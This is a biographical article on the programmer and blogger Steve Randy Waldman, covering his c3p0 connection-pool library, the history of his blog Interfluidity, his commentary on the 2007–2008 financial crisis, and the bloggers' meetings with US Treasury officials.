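# Steve Randy Waldman and the economics blog Interfluidity

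## Who is Steve Randy Waldman, and how did a programmer come to study finance?

Steve Randy Waldman is an American programmer who writes about finance, economics and politics on Interfluidity, a blog he began on 1 March 2006. Programmers are more likely to know him for c3p0, an open-source library that helps programs written in Java use databases. He came to finance as an adult and largely taught himself. Most of what is known about how he did so comes from his own posts and interviews.

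In the mid-2000s, an economics blog was a web page where one or a few writers posted dated entries, with the newest at the top. An entry might discuss a central bank's decision, a new paper or another blogger's mistake. Economists, traders, journalists and amateurs all wrote blogs, and none of them needed an editor's approval. Bloggers who disagreed with a post linked to it, and the software could then show that link and an excerpt below the original post, so that readers of either post could find the other. Most posts also had a comment section, where strangers could question the author in public and often get an answer.

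The replies to Mortgage Calculator's *Interview with Interfluidity's Steve Waldman* (2010) include notices of links from the political writer Matthew Yglesias and the finance blog Rortybomb. In another reply, a mortgage professional named Trevor Curran demanded to know what made Waldman an expert. Curran also complained about him on his own blog. Years later, in The Browser's *Interfluidity on the dynamics of capitalism and the fallacy of composition*, an interview from the covid pandemic, Waldman called the blogosphere the most extraordinary thing in his professional or intellectual life. He said writing in public took less courage then than it does now, because everyone understood a post to be a first draft.

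### c3p0 and other software

Waldman told The Browser that he had learned and taught Java for a long time. Little else about his early working life is on record. In a November 2009 Interfluidity post about a visit to the US Treasury, he mentioned that he once had to give technology demonstrations to "an endless stream of corporate backers". He did not name the firm or say whether it was his own.

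c3p0 is much better documented. Waldman described it in March 2024, on Interfluidity's technical notebook, as the one "hit" among the many open-source programs he has written. It is a connection pool. Before a program can look anything up in a database it has to open a connection, which means reaching the other machine, supplying a password and waiting while the database sets aside memory. That can take longer than the lookup. A pool keeps a stock of connections open and lends them out. Suppose that opening a connection takes 50 milliseconds and that a website serves 1,000 page views, each of which needs the database. If the site opens a new connection every time, it spends 50 seconds on opening connections. With a pool of ten it spends half a second, and each page view borrows a connection and gives it back.

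Lending connections is the difficult part, because hundreds of tasks may need one at the same instant and the pool must never give the same connection to two tasks. When Waldman wrote c3p0, Java had no standard tools for this coordination, so he built his own from the language's basic locks. More than twenty years later, he tried the library with Java's new lightweight threads, worried that so much locking would jam them. It ran well because he had taken care that no task would wait on anything slow while holding a lock.

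Waldman has given two dates for the first release of *c3p0*. In a short announcement on Interfluidity, he wrote that he first published it in 2002, but in the March 2024 post he wrote that he first released it in 2001, on the software-hosting site SourceForge. SourceForge's *c3p0* page gives a registration date of 16 April 2001, so a 2001 release is possible but not certain, since a developer can register a project well before releasing anything.

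Waldman says c3p0 was very widely used from the mid-2000s until the early 2010s. It is less popular now but still in use. MvnRepository (2024), an index of Java packages, ranked it fourth among connection pools and counted 642 other packages that used it. A tutorial on the programming site Baeldung recommends a pool "such as c3p0 or HikariCP" for most purposes. In April 2026 the software index ecosyste.ms recorded 1,317 "stars" for c3p0, which are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like.

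Waldman appears to maintain all this mostly alone. Sonatype's *c3p0* entry, in the main public store of Java packages, lists him as the only developer. He has left the library untouched for years at a time, and he wrote in 2024 that snide remarks about abandoned software made him feel like "a Very Bad Maintainer". Around then he released version 0.10.0, the first new version in a very long time.

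Several more have followed, partly for security reasons. A Java program can rebuild an object from a stream of bytes, and an attacker who supplies those bytes can sometimes misuse the code of a harmless library, as was possible with c3p0. On the library's GitHub page, Waldman urges users to update. Version 0.12.0 addressed the vulnerabilities, 0.13.0 removed the mechanism behind them, and 0.14.0 blocked a related attack. An automated GitHub notice shows that 0.14.0 was out by 6 June 2026. Waldman also invites comments on the library's page, but warns that he is "an abysmal correspondent".

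Waldman's manual for the library, *c3p0* (2006), lists Machinery For Change, Inc. as the copyright holder. A shortened form of the company's name, mchange, appears in the library's package name and in the email address on Waldman's August 2019 slides, *sbt-ethereum*. It is unknown whether the company did any other business.

The slides introduced a tool for working with Ethereum, a blockchain network on which people can run small programs that hold and transfer money. Waldman admitted in *Ethereum for humans*, on Interfluidity, that he had expected to finish the tool in a few months and had spent much of two years on it. He wanted to use it to publish little economic experiments for his readers to try. In the slides he complained that blockchain developers ran tens of big, expensive experiments when they could have run thousands of small, cheap ones. So more than a decade after he started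 the blog, he still intended his programming and his economics to be one project. He now works mostly in Scala, a language related to Java, and his programming notebook has posts as late as November 2025.

### From an online parliament to financial markets

Software also led him to finance. Waldman told Mortgage Calculator in January 2010 that he had begun as a Java programmer interested in group decisions as a technical problem. He imagined toolkits that would let the members of a nonprofit, the shareholders of a company or the citizens of a country design their own procedures for making decisions online.

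He defined a good decision as one that served the group's goals and was legitimate, and he thought these two requirements could conflict badly. A vote among a million people in a chat room would probably produce a foolish result, and a decision by a privileged class of experts would, in his view, fail on both counts. He wanted something in between, where people continually gained and lost influence. Because human attention was scarce, he also wanted everyone to get a hearing without everyone having to listen to everyone else.

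He came up with an "online, stochastic parliamentary system", stochastic meaning that chance plays a part in it. It would resemble a virtual US Congress, except that people could belong partly to a committee, and their degree of membership would keep changing. To decide which proposals got floor time, the software would send each new one to a small random group, then to successively larger groups as long as the responses were good. An unknown member's proposal would get the same start as a celebrity's. In a body of a million members with a first sample of one hundred, a worthless proposal would waste the time of only one hundred people.

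He could not solve the problem of cheating. Clever and fair schemes were easy to invent, he said, as long as people communicated only inside the system. When the stakes are high, they also pick up the telephone or buy advertisements in the *New York Times*. This is a serious problem for a design built on random samples, because the first hundred people are useful only if they judge the proposal more or less afresh. If a campaign has already reached them, their response mostly measures the campaign. Real parliaments still pass laws despite lobbying, but Waldman was trying to improve on them, and the improvement depended on people keeping to the procedure.

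Financial markets seemed to him to have got round this. Everyone in a market is "cheating", in the sense of looking for any edge available, yet societies use markets to allocate much of their labour and materials. He had only loose evidence that this worked, which was that societies that relied on financial markets seemed to do better than others. He was also drawn to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. If a copper mine floods, traders who hear of it bid up the price of copper, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine begin to use less. Markets even passed the test of legitimacy in a way, because, Waldman said, they make human choices look like facts of nature, which fascinated him.

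This account is recollection from some years later and may be tidied up, but a post from the blog's first month supports it. "Markets are mind, we are all neurons," Waldman (2006) wrote that March, in a passage about how markets guide people in choosing what to build, what skills to learn and where to live. He also had doubts about markets. On 31 March he noted that he had added a sentence saying that a bubble can grow unrestrained if nobody can profit from identifying it. He had a practical interest in the question, having told readers on 26 March that he had been betting heavily against US shares and the dollar for about a year and was losing. Ten days later he predicted "a bad financial hangover" from Americans' borrowing against their homes.

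His studies confirmed his doubt. He told Mortgage Calculator that real financial markets looked very little like the ones that someone who took Hayek's story seriously would invent. He gave Robin Hanson, an economist known for proposing betting markets as a way to make decisions, as an example of such a person. The institutions he read about seemed designed to hide information and shift losses onto others. Mortgage lending was the obvious example in 2010. Firms paid commissions on the day they made a loan and then sold the loan, so the people who approved it had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay. Waldman said that he quickly lost a libertarian prejudice that favoured whatever emerges naturally, and that the housing bubble and the persistent imbalances in the US economy helped to change his mind.

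Waldman once thought the challenge of the day was to build a system in which self-interest would supply every social good and nobody would need to be virtuous. By 2010 he had "done a full 180" and believed that no system could do this. He was still interested in the question he had started with as a programmer, and hoped that better-designed markets might become useful tools for collective choice.

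### Three exams and no charter

Waldman said in 2010 that he had begun with textbooks, moved on to the curriculum for the CFA exams, and was by then in graduate school. As of January 2010 he held no advanced degree. The CFA exams are three professional tests in investment analysis set by the CFA Institute, which awards a charter to candidates who pass them and have relevant work experience. Waldman had passed all three but held no charter because, as he later told The Browser, he never had the work experience. He said the programme still suited him, as someone who "has a difficult time integrating into institutions", because it gave him a full professional curriculum and a test at the end to frighten him into learning it.

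The graduate school was probably the University of Kentucky. In March 2006, in one of his first posts, Waldman wrote that he had been trying without success to get back into academia. A year later he announced on Interfluidity that he was living in Lexington, where the university is. A copy of the Wikipedia article about him says he attended Kentucky and the New College of Florida, citing only his LinkedIn profile. It is not known what he studied at Kentucky or whether he finished.

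Waldman's record has left people unsure what to call him. The same copy gives his discipline as "cultural economics", a term for the economics of the arts or for the study of how culture affects economic behaviour. That looks like a mistake, since the interests he describes range from collective choice to finance and hardly touch either subject. Another copy, WordDisk's *Steve Randy Waldman*, labels him an "American economist", which is defensible only if anyone who writes seriously about economics counts as an economist. Waldman has described himself more modestly, as a finance blogger in 2010 and as "a slime mold with a cable modem" when discussing his invitation to the Treasury. He told The Browser that he was not sure he had an area of expertise, unless it was programming.

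### Brad Setser's comment section

Waldman said in 2010 that much of his education in economics came from blogs, and he owed the most to Brad Setser's. Setser, an economist who writes about international flows of money, blogged in the mid-2000s at RGE Monitor, an economics website. In August 2009, when Setser gave up blogging for a job at the White House, Waldman wrote a farewell on Interfluidity. He wrote that it was no exaggeration to say Setser's blogging had altered the course of his own life.

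Waldman was a Java programmer curious about economics when he stumbled on Setser's blog. The posts were long and technical, and he learned "an incredible amount" by trying to make sense of them. At first he only read, but before long he was commenting with what he called annoying frequency. He credited the experience with changing his thinking and the direction of his career, and added that in a just world he would have paid Setser a lot of money in tuition.

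He used the comparison with a university more than once. He told Mortgage Calculator that comment sections had been like small seminars, and that they inspired him "to learn in order to speak". Unlike someone reading a textbook, a person who wants to object in front of Setser and his regular readers first has to find out what he is objecting to, and they will quickly tell him if he has got it wrong.

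Waldman has not said whether he found Setser before or after he opened his first finance textbook, so the events in the farewell and the 2010 interview can't be put in a single order. Setser wrote mainly about the US trade deficit and the foreign lending that paid for it, and imbalances in the US economy were among the reasons Waldman lost faith in financial markets. He may well have learned to worry about them on Setser's blog. By early 2006 he felt that he was outgrowing, and perhaps abusing, other people's comment sections, and that March he started his own blog.

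## How did Interfluidity begin, and what has become of it?

Waldman published Interfluidity's first post on 1 March 2006. It was a few sentences long, and he called it a placeholder, "forgettable, regrettable", while he tried to get the graphics and the look of the page right. He supposed it was also a new beginning of some kind.

Waldman's first substantive post came the next day. He wrote that he had mostly written out of obligation, and that when he wrote by choice it was usually because something was wrong, as it was now. He said he had started a thousand projects and not quite finished them, lost money on foolish risks, and failed in his attempts to return to academic life. He thought what he had to offer might be "revolutionary even", but that it would do nobody any good while it stayed in his head. He also mentioned that this was his second blog. He linked to the first without naming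 it, and it is unclear which blog that was.

The name comes from the same complaint, that something in him was blocked and "not flowing". Interfluidity was his "attempt somehow to flow". He didn't explain the "inter". It may refer to a flow between people, since he wanted other people to read his thoughts, but this is a guess.

Waldman was living in Constanța, a Romanian port on the Black Sea. On 15 March he used the blog to seek a tenant for an office that had been empty for five months. The advertisement got one comment, while most of his posts on economics that month got none.

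### Overflow from other people's comments

Interfluidity gave Waldman room for comments that didn't fit on other people's blogs. Two regulars on Brad Setser's blog, who signed as HZ and DF, had touched on the question of what money is. Waldman wrote a long reply, decided it had too little to do with Setser's post to leave there, and published it on Interfluidity on the blog's third day. HZ came over to discuss it, and by 6 March Waldman had turned their conversation into another post.

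He also wanted company. He told The Browser that a blogger writes alone at home but still contributes to a conversation. He advised anyone who wanted to do something meaningful to "find some way of doing it socially that you can live with". He found it difficult to join an institution, and a blog let him work socially without doing so.

He wrote sixteen posts that March, including "Dollar Hegemony", "China and the folly of positive real interest rates" and "Bubbles and the bias against shorts", according to Interfluidity's *Archive for March 2006* (2006). At least five were connected to comment sections on other blogs, four on Setser's and one on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. Some had begun as comments, while "Dollar Hegemony" appeared first on Interfluidity and then in a thread on Setser's blog.

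One of the adapted comments, from 20 March, is a fair example of how he worked. US consumer prices were rising only moderately overall, so he went through the detailed tables and separated what foreigners could compete to supply from what they could not. Household furnishings and operations had risen 0.6 per cent in a year, but the part of that category that covers maids, gardeners and movers had risen 5 per cent. Restaurant food had gone up faster than groceries. He concluded that cheap imports were hiding inflation, and that foreign central banks were causing both by buying US assets, which kept borrowing cheap in America and their own countries' goods cheap to import. The evidence is weaker than he made it sound, because service prices tend to rise faster than goods prices in ordinary times too. But he did report a case that fitted his argument poorly, hairdressing and similar services,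 which had gone up only 2.5 per cent.

Some posts were lighter. In one he recommended a novel about a man who falls in love with the Hungarian language, and in another he wondered whether a rise in the price of beef noodles in Lanzhou, China, from 27 cents a bowl to almost 31, was an early sign of inflation. He had written the noodle post for another site, bitsofnews.com, and said he would try to write for it regularly and repost the results. The sixteen posts received 22 comments in all, and ten of the posts received none.

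Waldman kept an "update history" under many posts, listing every change with its date and time, as programmers do for their code. On 17 March 2006 he recorded that he had changed "Wild West" to "Wild East" in a sentence about Chinese capitalism. Three weeks after publishing the post on bubbles, he cut a phrase "because the sentence was too long and wordy". He was still keeping these histories on the main blog in 2023, though he allowed himself an hour or two after posting to make corrections without recording them.

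### Silences and commenters

Waldman never posted as methodically as he made corrections. When he returned to Interfluidity on 29 March 2007, by then in Lexington, Kentucky, he apologised for a "prolonged silence" and months of unanswered mail, and said he hoped to write "semi-regularly". In May 2008, after nearly a month without a post, he told readers that he would disappear again and suggested they think of him as a secret agent or a victim of alien abduction. That November he apologised for staying out of his comment threads and said he still read every word.

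When Waldman posted nothing for a month in 2008, his readers kept up a discussion in the comments on his previous post, which he found extraordinary. On New Year's Day 2009 he wrote that the comments on Interfluidity were almost always better than the posts.

Interfluidity's *Capital can't be measured*, a post about bank accounting, drew 58 responses in the spring of 2010, although some were automatic notices of links from other blogs. A reader called mindbender pointed out that Waldman had misdated Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy by ten days, and Waldman corrected it with thanks. He answered other readers individually, often at length. He replied to one of them, nadezhda, three times in a row, and in the last reply he apologized for having to rush off before he had done justice to her points.

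The same post helps to date the blog's move to WordPress, a blogging program. Waldman's November 2009 post about visiting the Treasury survives in an older page format, which shows only a count of the links from elsewhere. Under "Capital can't be measured", excerpts from the linking posts appear among the comments, as WordPress displays them. The blog mbablogreader (2010) quoted that post on 7 April 2010, so Waldman probably made the move in the five months between. The date is uncertain because he also copied his older posts into WordPress, so a post's present format doesn't prove where he first published it.

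The list of monthly archives beside *Unfinished* (2026), his most recent post on the site, shows roughly how steadily he wrote after that, though a month with one short notice counts the same as a month with five essays. He posted in nine months of 2012 and in ten months of both 2013 and 2014. From 2015 to 2019 he posted in at most seven months a year, and in only three in 2017. Work on his Ethereum tool probably took up part of that time. He then revived the blog, posting every month from March 2020 through December 2021 except November 2021, and in ten months of 2022. He posted in three months of 2023, six of 2024 and none of 2025.

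### A place for first drafts

On 21 February 2023 Waldman opened a second site, the drafts blog, with a post called *Hello!* (2023) that explained why he was writing less. He had already complained to The Browser that once bloggers became professionals, the individual pieces got much better but the conversation got worse, and he now applied that complaint to himself. Because blogging had become a route into journalism and academic reputation, he wrote, he and others had felt obliged to police the quality of what they published, until each post was a sort of résumé item. He added that much of the conversation had moved to Twitter, and that Google's closure of Reader, a program for following blogs, had made matters worse. On the new site he planned to write and publish each post in a single sitting, and he hoped to include many bad takes.

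The experiment worked at first. He had published six drafts in little more than a week when he told his longtime readers about it at the start of March, in Interfluidity's *Drafts (meta)*. He wrote that having a readership had made him cautious and that he had "largely stopped writing". He had posted in ten months of the previous year, so this was an exaggeration unless he meant the quick, unguarded writing he was trying to recover.

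Some readers doubted the diagnosis. One told him that the competition of résumés was "just in your head" and that it made no sense to write less because more people wanted to read him. Peter Dorman, an author and former teacher who still blogged occasionally, thought the real change was that far fewer people now read blogs or replied to them. He also saw the drafts blog's lack of a comment section as a flaw, because he thought that if anything in blogging was still worth saving, it was the comment thread.

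The omission was partly a result of how Waldman had built the site. WordPress keeps posts and comments in a database and assembles a page when someone requests it. The drafts blog is a static site. A program Waldman wrote himself turns his text into finished pages beforehand, and the server only hands them out. Such a site is simple and hard to break, but it has no place of its own to store readers' comments. Waldman wanted to let people reply on Mastodon, a social network of many independently run servers, and to show their replies beneath his posts.

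On the drafts blog, he gave up update histories and changed posts as he pleased. Readers could still check his changes because he published the site through git, a system programmers use to keep every saved version of their files. Unlike the main blog, the drafts blog did not e-mail each post to readers, because knowing that every post would be e-mailed had discouraged him from writing.

### Feeds, archives and a technical notebook

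Waldman added a third site, a technical notebook, on 20 May 2023. By November 2025 he had written 38 posts there, ten of them in 2025, when the main blog had none. Much of his writing was about publishing tools, some of which he needed because his own work was now in so many places.

Readers had to follow the main blog, the drafts blog, the notebook and a series of Mastodon accounts. Each has an RSS feed, a file listing its recent posts in a standard format that other programs can read. In July 2023 Waldman wrote a program, unify-rss, to merge these into one feed of all his blogs and another that also included the short posts. Interfluidity's *Building a resilient RSS feed unifier with ZIO* (2023) explains that if a site does not respond, the program tries again every six seconds for up to a minute, then merges the rest without it, so that one broken server cannot block the whole feed. The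 program ran continuously at first, but in November he changed it to run every half hour and save the merged feeds as ordinary files, which he thought less "sexy" but simpler.

Another program, fossilphant, turns the old posts that Mastodon users can download from their accounts into a website that anyone can read. Waldman had moved from one Mastodon server to a second and then a third, leaving his old posts behind, and he published archives of his first two accounts. He offered the program to others in Interfluidity's *Where am I?* (2023), written that October to explain why the main blog had gone quiet. Two years later he extended it to Bluesky, another social network. A third program, feedletter, lets him send posts from a feed to Mastodon and Bluesky or by e-mail.

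Waldman runs all this himself but still depends on large companies. In a short post archived under *Steve Randy Waldman*, he complained that Apple's mail service was rejecting his newsletters, although he sent them infrequently and only to people who had confirmed that they wanted them.

By October 2023, Waldman had been holding online "office hours" for live conversation almost every Friday for more than two years. That year he moved them from Zoom to video software on his own server. When a reader asked what was on topic, he replied that the talks were random and sprawling and covered whatever people brought up.

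### "Unfinished"

Waldman posted nothing on the main blog for more than two years after September 2024. He kept posting on the drafts blog until at least 3 May 2026, when he wrote about the US standard tax deduction. On 9 November 2026 he returned to the main blog with "Unfinished", which he said would be the last post there published through WordPress "if all goes well". He intended to keep writing, saying that he had "hardly started" and had a long backlog, but that it had been a hard year for writing.

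The site will become a front page of some kind, and Waldman directed readers to the drafts blog and the technical notebook, where he now blogs "actively" (his quotation marks). E-mail subscribers to the main blog will get the drafts blog instead unless they object. He promised to preserve the permanent address of every old post and as many other links as he could. His own link to the blog's beginning still uses an address from before WordPress. That address contains a timestamp, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, for 1:25 a.m. Eastern time on 1 March 2006, six minutes before the time on the placeholder.

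Readers still cannot comment on either of the newer blogs. Waldman listed adding comments among the many projects he had "flaked on", and said he had ideas for it but could not promise a date. He appears to have posted nothing more on the main site by early December 2026.

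## What part did Interfluidity play among economics blogs in the financial crisis?

Interfluidity drew few comments in its first weeks, but by the following year other bloggers were recommending it. On 2 May 2007 the Australian economist Nicholas Gruen introduced Waldman to Club Troppo's readers with *In case you don't know of him . . . Steve Randy Waldman* (2007). Gruen warned that Waldman did not post very often and advised readers to follow him with a feed reader.

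Gruen relayed Waldman's argument that the United States had "Dutch disease", economists' name for the harm that a boom in one export can do to the others. When the Netherlands began selling natural gas abroad, its currency rose and its manufactured goods became too expensive for foreign customers. In Waldman's view, America's booming export was IOUs, and foreigners paid so well for them that the economy was shifting towards producing more. People can plan for the slow exhaustion of a gas field, but the high price of American debt might disappear overnight. Gruen also mentioned a worry found in many of Waldman's posts, that financial markets were dividing risk into parcels that looked manageable while perhaps making a rare disaster worse. Three months later the market for mortgage debt seized up. That fits the worry about parcelled risk better than the one about foreign lenders, who kept buying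 US government bonds throughout the crisis.

### "This is a bailout"

By December 2007 banks had become wary of lending to one another. A US bank that struggled to borrow from other banks could go to the "discount window" of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but few did, because the Fed charged extra and other banks took such borrowing as a sign of weakness. On 12 December the Fed announced the Term Auction Facility, under which it would decide how much to lend and let banks bid for the money. It would offer $40 billion within weeks, while its direct lending was usually below $1 billion.

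Waldman wrote the post quickly before a meeting and published it without proofreading. He argued that the auctions would quietly abolish the penalty for borrowing from the Fed. To lend so much so fast, the Fed would need bids from sound banks, which would bid low because they could borrow cheaply elsewhere. Every winning bidder paid the same rate, so weak banks would get the low rate too. The usual penalty was half a percentage point a year, or only about $400,000 on a one-month loan of $1 billion. More importantly, a bank whose collateral frightened private lenders could now borrow without alarming anybody. Waldman called this a bailout because the Fed would be taking a risk that the market refused to take.

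In Econbrowser's *Term auction facility*, James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, recommended the post to readers who wanted a second opinion. He had found it through another blog, Economist's View. Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, had a similar suspicion about the Fed's plan. Econlib (2007), an economics website, quoted him asking whether it was "a collateral pledge disguised as a liquidity injection". A couple of bloggers who linked to Waldman called him Randy. "I'm Steve!" he wrote in an update that evening, explaining that he used his middle name to distinguish himself from a more famous Steve Waldman.

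Accrued Interest (2007), a pseudonymous blogger on the bond market, granted that the Fed's auction plan was a bailout as Waldman defined the word, but thought the term "sensationalist". He saw the auctions as only an alternative to the discount window. Waldman replied in Interfluidity's *When a rose is not a rose* (2007) that the discount window had never mattered much because banks hardly used it, whereas the Fed wanted banks to use the auctions heavily. He expected the auctions to outlast the year-end squeeze that some commentators thought they were meant to address. He was right, and in March 2008 the Fed announced that it would raise them to $100 billion, as Hamilton reported on Econbrowser.

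Waldman had called the plan brilliant, but had to explain that he meant only from the point of view of officials who wanted the crisis to go away. He opposed it himself. He wrote that the financial industry had steered enormous resources into the wrong uses, and that the country should let it go and build a better one.

Other writers soon used his arguments. Yves Smith, the pseudonymous founder of the finance blog Naked Capitalism, took up his view that bailouts can be useful but that propping up overvalued assets only adds to the damage. In Naked Capitalism's *Good Bailouts Versus Bad Bailouts* (2008), she applied this view to a proposal to revive the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency of the 1930s, and concluded that it would be a bad bailout. In March, Hamilton quoted Waldman's explanation of why no large bank was likely to default on the Fed while the crisis lasted.

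Waldman passed on other people's discoveries as well. When the Fed helped JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns that month, Waldman (2008) pointed readers to details the blogger MacroMan had found, and explained that the Fed's "loan" was actually an investment fund that the Fed and JPMorgan were creating for another firm, BlackRock, to manage. It is unknown how many people read Interfluidity in these years, but its readers clearly included economists and financial writers with audiences of their own.

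### Eight bloggers at the Treasury

In late October 2009 the US Treasury's public affairs office e-mailed bloggers, probably 26 of them, inviting them to discuss the government's response to the crisis. The *New York Times* put the number at about 20, in a report excerpted by Talking Biz News. David Merkel, an investment writer who attended, got a list of the absentees from a Treasury employee and published 18 names, including Felix Salmon and Brad DeLong, in a post that also ran on TraderPlanet.

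The other eight came to Washington on Monday 2 November at their own expense. They were Waldman, Merkel, Cowen, Smith, Accrued Interest, the bond-market writer John Jansen, Michael Panzner of the blog Financial Armageddon, and a former equities trader who wrote as Kid Dynamite. Merkel wrote on The Aleph Blog that he had expected a room full of newspaper reporters and was surprised to find only bloggers. The Treasury allowed them to describe the discussion but not to quote or name the officials.

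The meeting lasted two hours, and officials came in shifts of 20 to 40 minutes. On Interfluidity, Waldman described himself as "stenographer to power" and set out their case. The officials said that the bank rescues had worked, that since President Obama took office more money had come back from the financial system than the government had put in, and that several emergency programmes had ended or soon would.

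The officials also defended the stress tests of early 2009, in which regulators estimated how the largest banks would fare in a deeper recession and told those with too little capital to raise more. They said that nobody at the Treasury had known what the tests would show, and that the banks had not negotiated the results. The Treasury had promised to provide any capital that a bank could not raise privately. By the officials' account, private investors put up the money once they could see the banks' true condition, except for one lender, GMAC.

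Unemployment had by then risen above the level in the tests' worse scenario. Officials replied that the banks were earning more than the tests had assumed, and one added that unemployment was a poor predictor of mortgage defaults. Merkel, who had done similar analyses for insurers, thought the official who said this was misreading history. If a woman who owes $180,000 on a house worth $200,000 loses her job, she can sell the house and repay the loan, so the records show unemployment but no default. If the house is worth only $150,000, a sale leaves her $30,000 short and she may well default. Merkel wrote that for seventy years US house prices had not fallen far enough to show how often that would happen.

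Waldman objected that much of the good news on the banks' balance sheets depended on the government's contingent liabilities, which are promises to pay if something goes wrong. Such promises cost little at first but may cost a great deal later, like the risks with which the banks had ruined themselves.

Waldman spent most of his time on regulation. He preferred "structural" rules, which limit what sort of firm a bank can be, to "supervisory" ones, which rely on officials to watch it. An official pointed out that limits on size would not be enough, because a smaller firm can also be dangerous if many others depend on it. Waldman proposed a rising tax on each of the things that make a firm indispensable, until being indispensable was no longer profitable. Accrued Interest jokingly called this a Pigouvian tax on being important, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who recommended taxing activities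 that harm bystanders.

Accrued Interest did not like the idea. In *Financial Regulation* (2009), he doubted that regulators would ever stand up to banks in good times and wanted the government to concentrate on containing the damage when a bank failed. He suggested an insurance fund, like the one for bank deposits, to protect firms holding certain contracts with the failed bank. He and Waldman shared the goal that any financial firm should be able to fail, but disagreed about nearly everything else.

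Waldman appears more polite in his own account than in Kid Dynamite's. In *A Sit Down With Senior Treasury Officials* (2009), on Kid Dynamite's World, the quote of the day was Waldman's remark to an official about the reform plan: "I've read your bill, and it's terrible - no offense." Kid Dynamite also described an awkward exchange that Waldman left out. When an official said the Treasury had designed the stress tests to restore confidence, Kid Dynamite objected that they should have been meant to find out which banks were insolvent. Several officials protested at once and explained that the tests restored confidence by showing how much capital each bank needed and making it raise that amount. Waldman recorded only the tidier version, in which the sole purpose was a fair accounting. His list is a good guide to what the officials wanted to convey, but it does not show that some of it was a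 correction made under pressure.

Accrued Interest was more generous to his hosts. He conceded that the stress tests he had once criticised had worked, and admitted that it was "just plain cool" to be inside the Treasury. Some readers accused him of being starstruck. He answered that he had changed his mind about the stress tests before the visit, and that none of the bloggers had agreed with the Treasury on much.

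Panzner noticed that the officials sounded more worried than they did in public. He wrote in the Huffington Post that several told the group that what could still go wrong kept them awake at night. The Thursday before, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had told an audience in Chicago that one could say "with confidence" that the financial system was stable.

Accounts differ on whether Geithner attended the meeting, because most of the bloggers kept their promise not to name anyone. Accrued Interest wrote the next day that the officials included "the Secretary himself". PR Daily's *Treasury Department reaches out to bloggers* and James Kwak's *Treasury and the Blogs* (2009), in The Baseline Scenario, also place Geithner at the meeting, though Kwak was not there. Smith later named two presenters, Lee Sachs and Michael Barr, but did not mention Geithner. Geithner probably did attend, at least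 for one shift, since Accrued Interest was in the room and had no obvious reason to make it up.

Kwak was mainly interested in Waldman's exchange about the size of banks, which he quoted to attack the official's position. He agreed that a firm's connections can make it dangerous, but thought officials were using this minor point to deflect the complaint about big banks. He had always used "big" to mean the total damage a firm would do if it failed. His example was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. As he remembered it, the fund had $4 billion of its own capital, about $130 billion in assets, and derivatives contracts with a face value of $1.4 trillion. Kwak did not discuss the tax Waldman had proposed as a remedy.

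### "Corrupted, a little"

Waldman thought the officials' behaviour was more interesting than anything they said. He had sat at a table that, according to a passing tour guide, had belonged to Franklin Roosevelt, and had refused the cookies on principle. Even so, he left with more sympathy for the officials than when he arrived, and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". He argued that few people knowingly do something crooked, but most find it hard to be severe with someone who has been pleasant to them. He thought this was a good reason for Treasury officials not to spend too much time with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan.

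Waldman also admired the officials' technique. One of them answered several hard questions by warmly agreeing that the problem was important, then saying he thought it was probably not the most important one. The questioner then had to argue about priorities with someone who dealt with them every day. Another tactic was using the bloggers' first names, which were printed on large cards in front of them. Waldman acknowledged that some of this might not have been deliberate.

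The Treasury wanted publicity. Kwak gave officials credit for understanding that "it's a little harder to criticize someone after you've met him". One of his readers, Ted, was angrier. He said the bloggers should have refused to keep the officials anonymous, and asked what new information they had got in return. Kid Dynamite replied that if he had refused, he would have got no access. When Ted pressed him, he said he could offer his readers the Treasury's defence of its actions and its reactions to questions. Merkel, who had given up five hours and paid $17 for parking, pointed out that the Treasury had got several critical posts from him.

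Those posts are good evidence that the Treasury had not persuaded anyone to keep quiet. But they also explained the Treasury's arguments, at length and mostly fairly, to readers who were inclined to dismiss them, and a public affairs office could reasonably count that as a success.

### August 2010 and the mortgage programme

The Treasury held a second session in March 2010, mainly for journalists and political bloggers. Mother Jones' *Anonymous SAO* (2010) does not list Waldman among the guests. Mother Jones' *Anonymous SAO Continued* (2010) reports that Matthew Yglesias, one of the guests, said afterwards that his two conversations with Geithner had mostly taught him how little one could learn about the Treasury by talking to Geithner.

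Waldman went back to the Treasury on 16 August 2010 with Cowen, Smith, Cowen's co-blogger Alex Tabarrok, Mike Konczal of Rortybomb, and the investment writers Phil Davis and John Lounsbury. Lounsbury (2010), in *An Afternoon at the Treasury Dept*, wrote that the Treasury planned four to six such meetings a year. This time the bloggers could name those present, who included Geithner. Smith reported in Naked Capitalism's *Some Econobloggers Visit the Treasury* that he arrived at 4.30 and stayed for 50 minutes, 20 more than planned.

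Smith thought the Treasury saw these meetings as cheap marketing that might or might not work. She was not very worried about being won over, because the visits were rare, took the bloggers' time and money, and offered them little. Waldman was less sure of himself. In Interfluidity's *Monday at the Treasury*, he wrote that he was very angry with the Treasury but found Geithner "fun to argue with" and felt he had been "neutered a bit". A reader accused him of having eaten the cookies this time.

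Over drinks after the meeting, Smith told Konczal and Waldman that she was not certain there was anything to write about, and both nodded. Within a week Waldman had published several thousand words, and one paragraph started an argument.

The government had presented the Home Affordable Modification Program, or HAMP, as help for people struggling with their mortgages. Borrowers made reduced payments for a trial period, after which the bank might make the reduction permanent. Officials told the bloggers that even if most applicants eventually defaulted, the programme had prevented a wave of foreclosures when the financial system could least have withstood it. Some of the bloggers murmured "extend and pretend", a phrase for prolonging a bad loan to avoid admitting the loss. Waldman called it "extend-and-don't-even-bother-to-pretend". He wrote that officials had rescued the banks, not the homeowners.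 He believed they had done so because they sincerely confused the existing banks with the economy as a whole, not because they were cruel.

Konczal corroborates Waldman's account. He heard the same thing and was surprised enough to ask officials to repeat it. In *Bloggers at the Treasury* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 25 August 2010), Dean Starkman credited Waldman with crystallising much of the discussion. The blogger Atrios disagreed with the ending of Waldman's paragraph, writing that it was cruel to announce a programme for homeowners when its real purpose was to help banks. This partly persuaded Salmon, who by then was blogging for Reuters.

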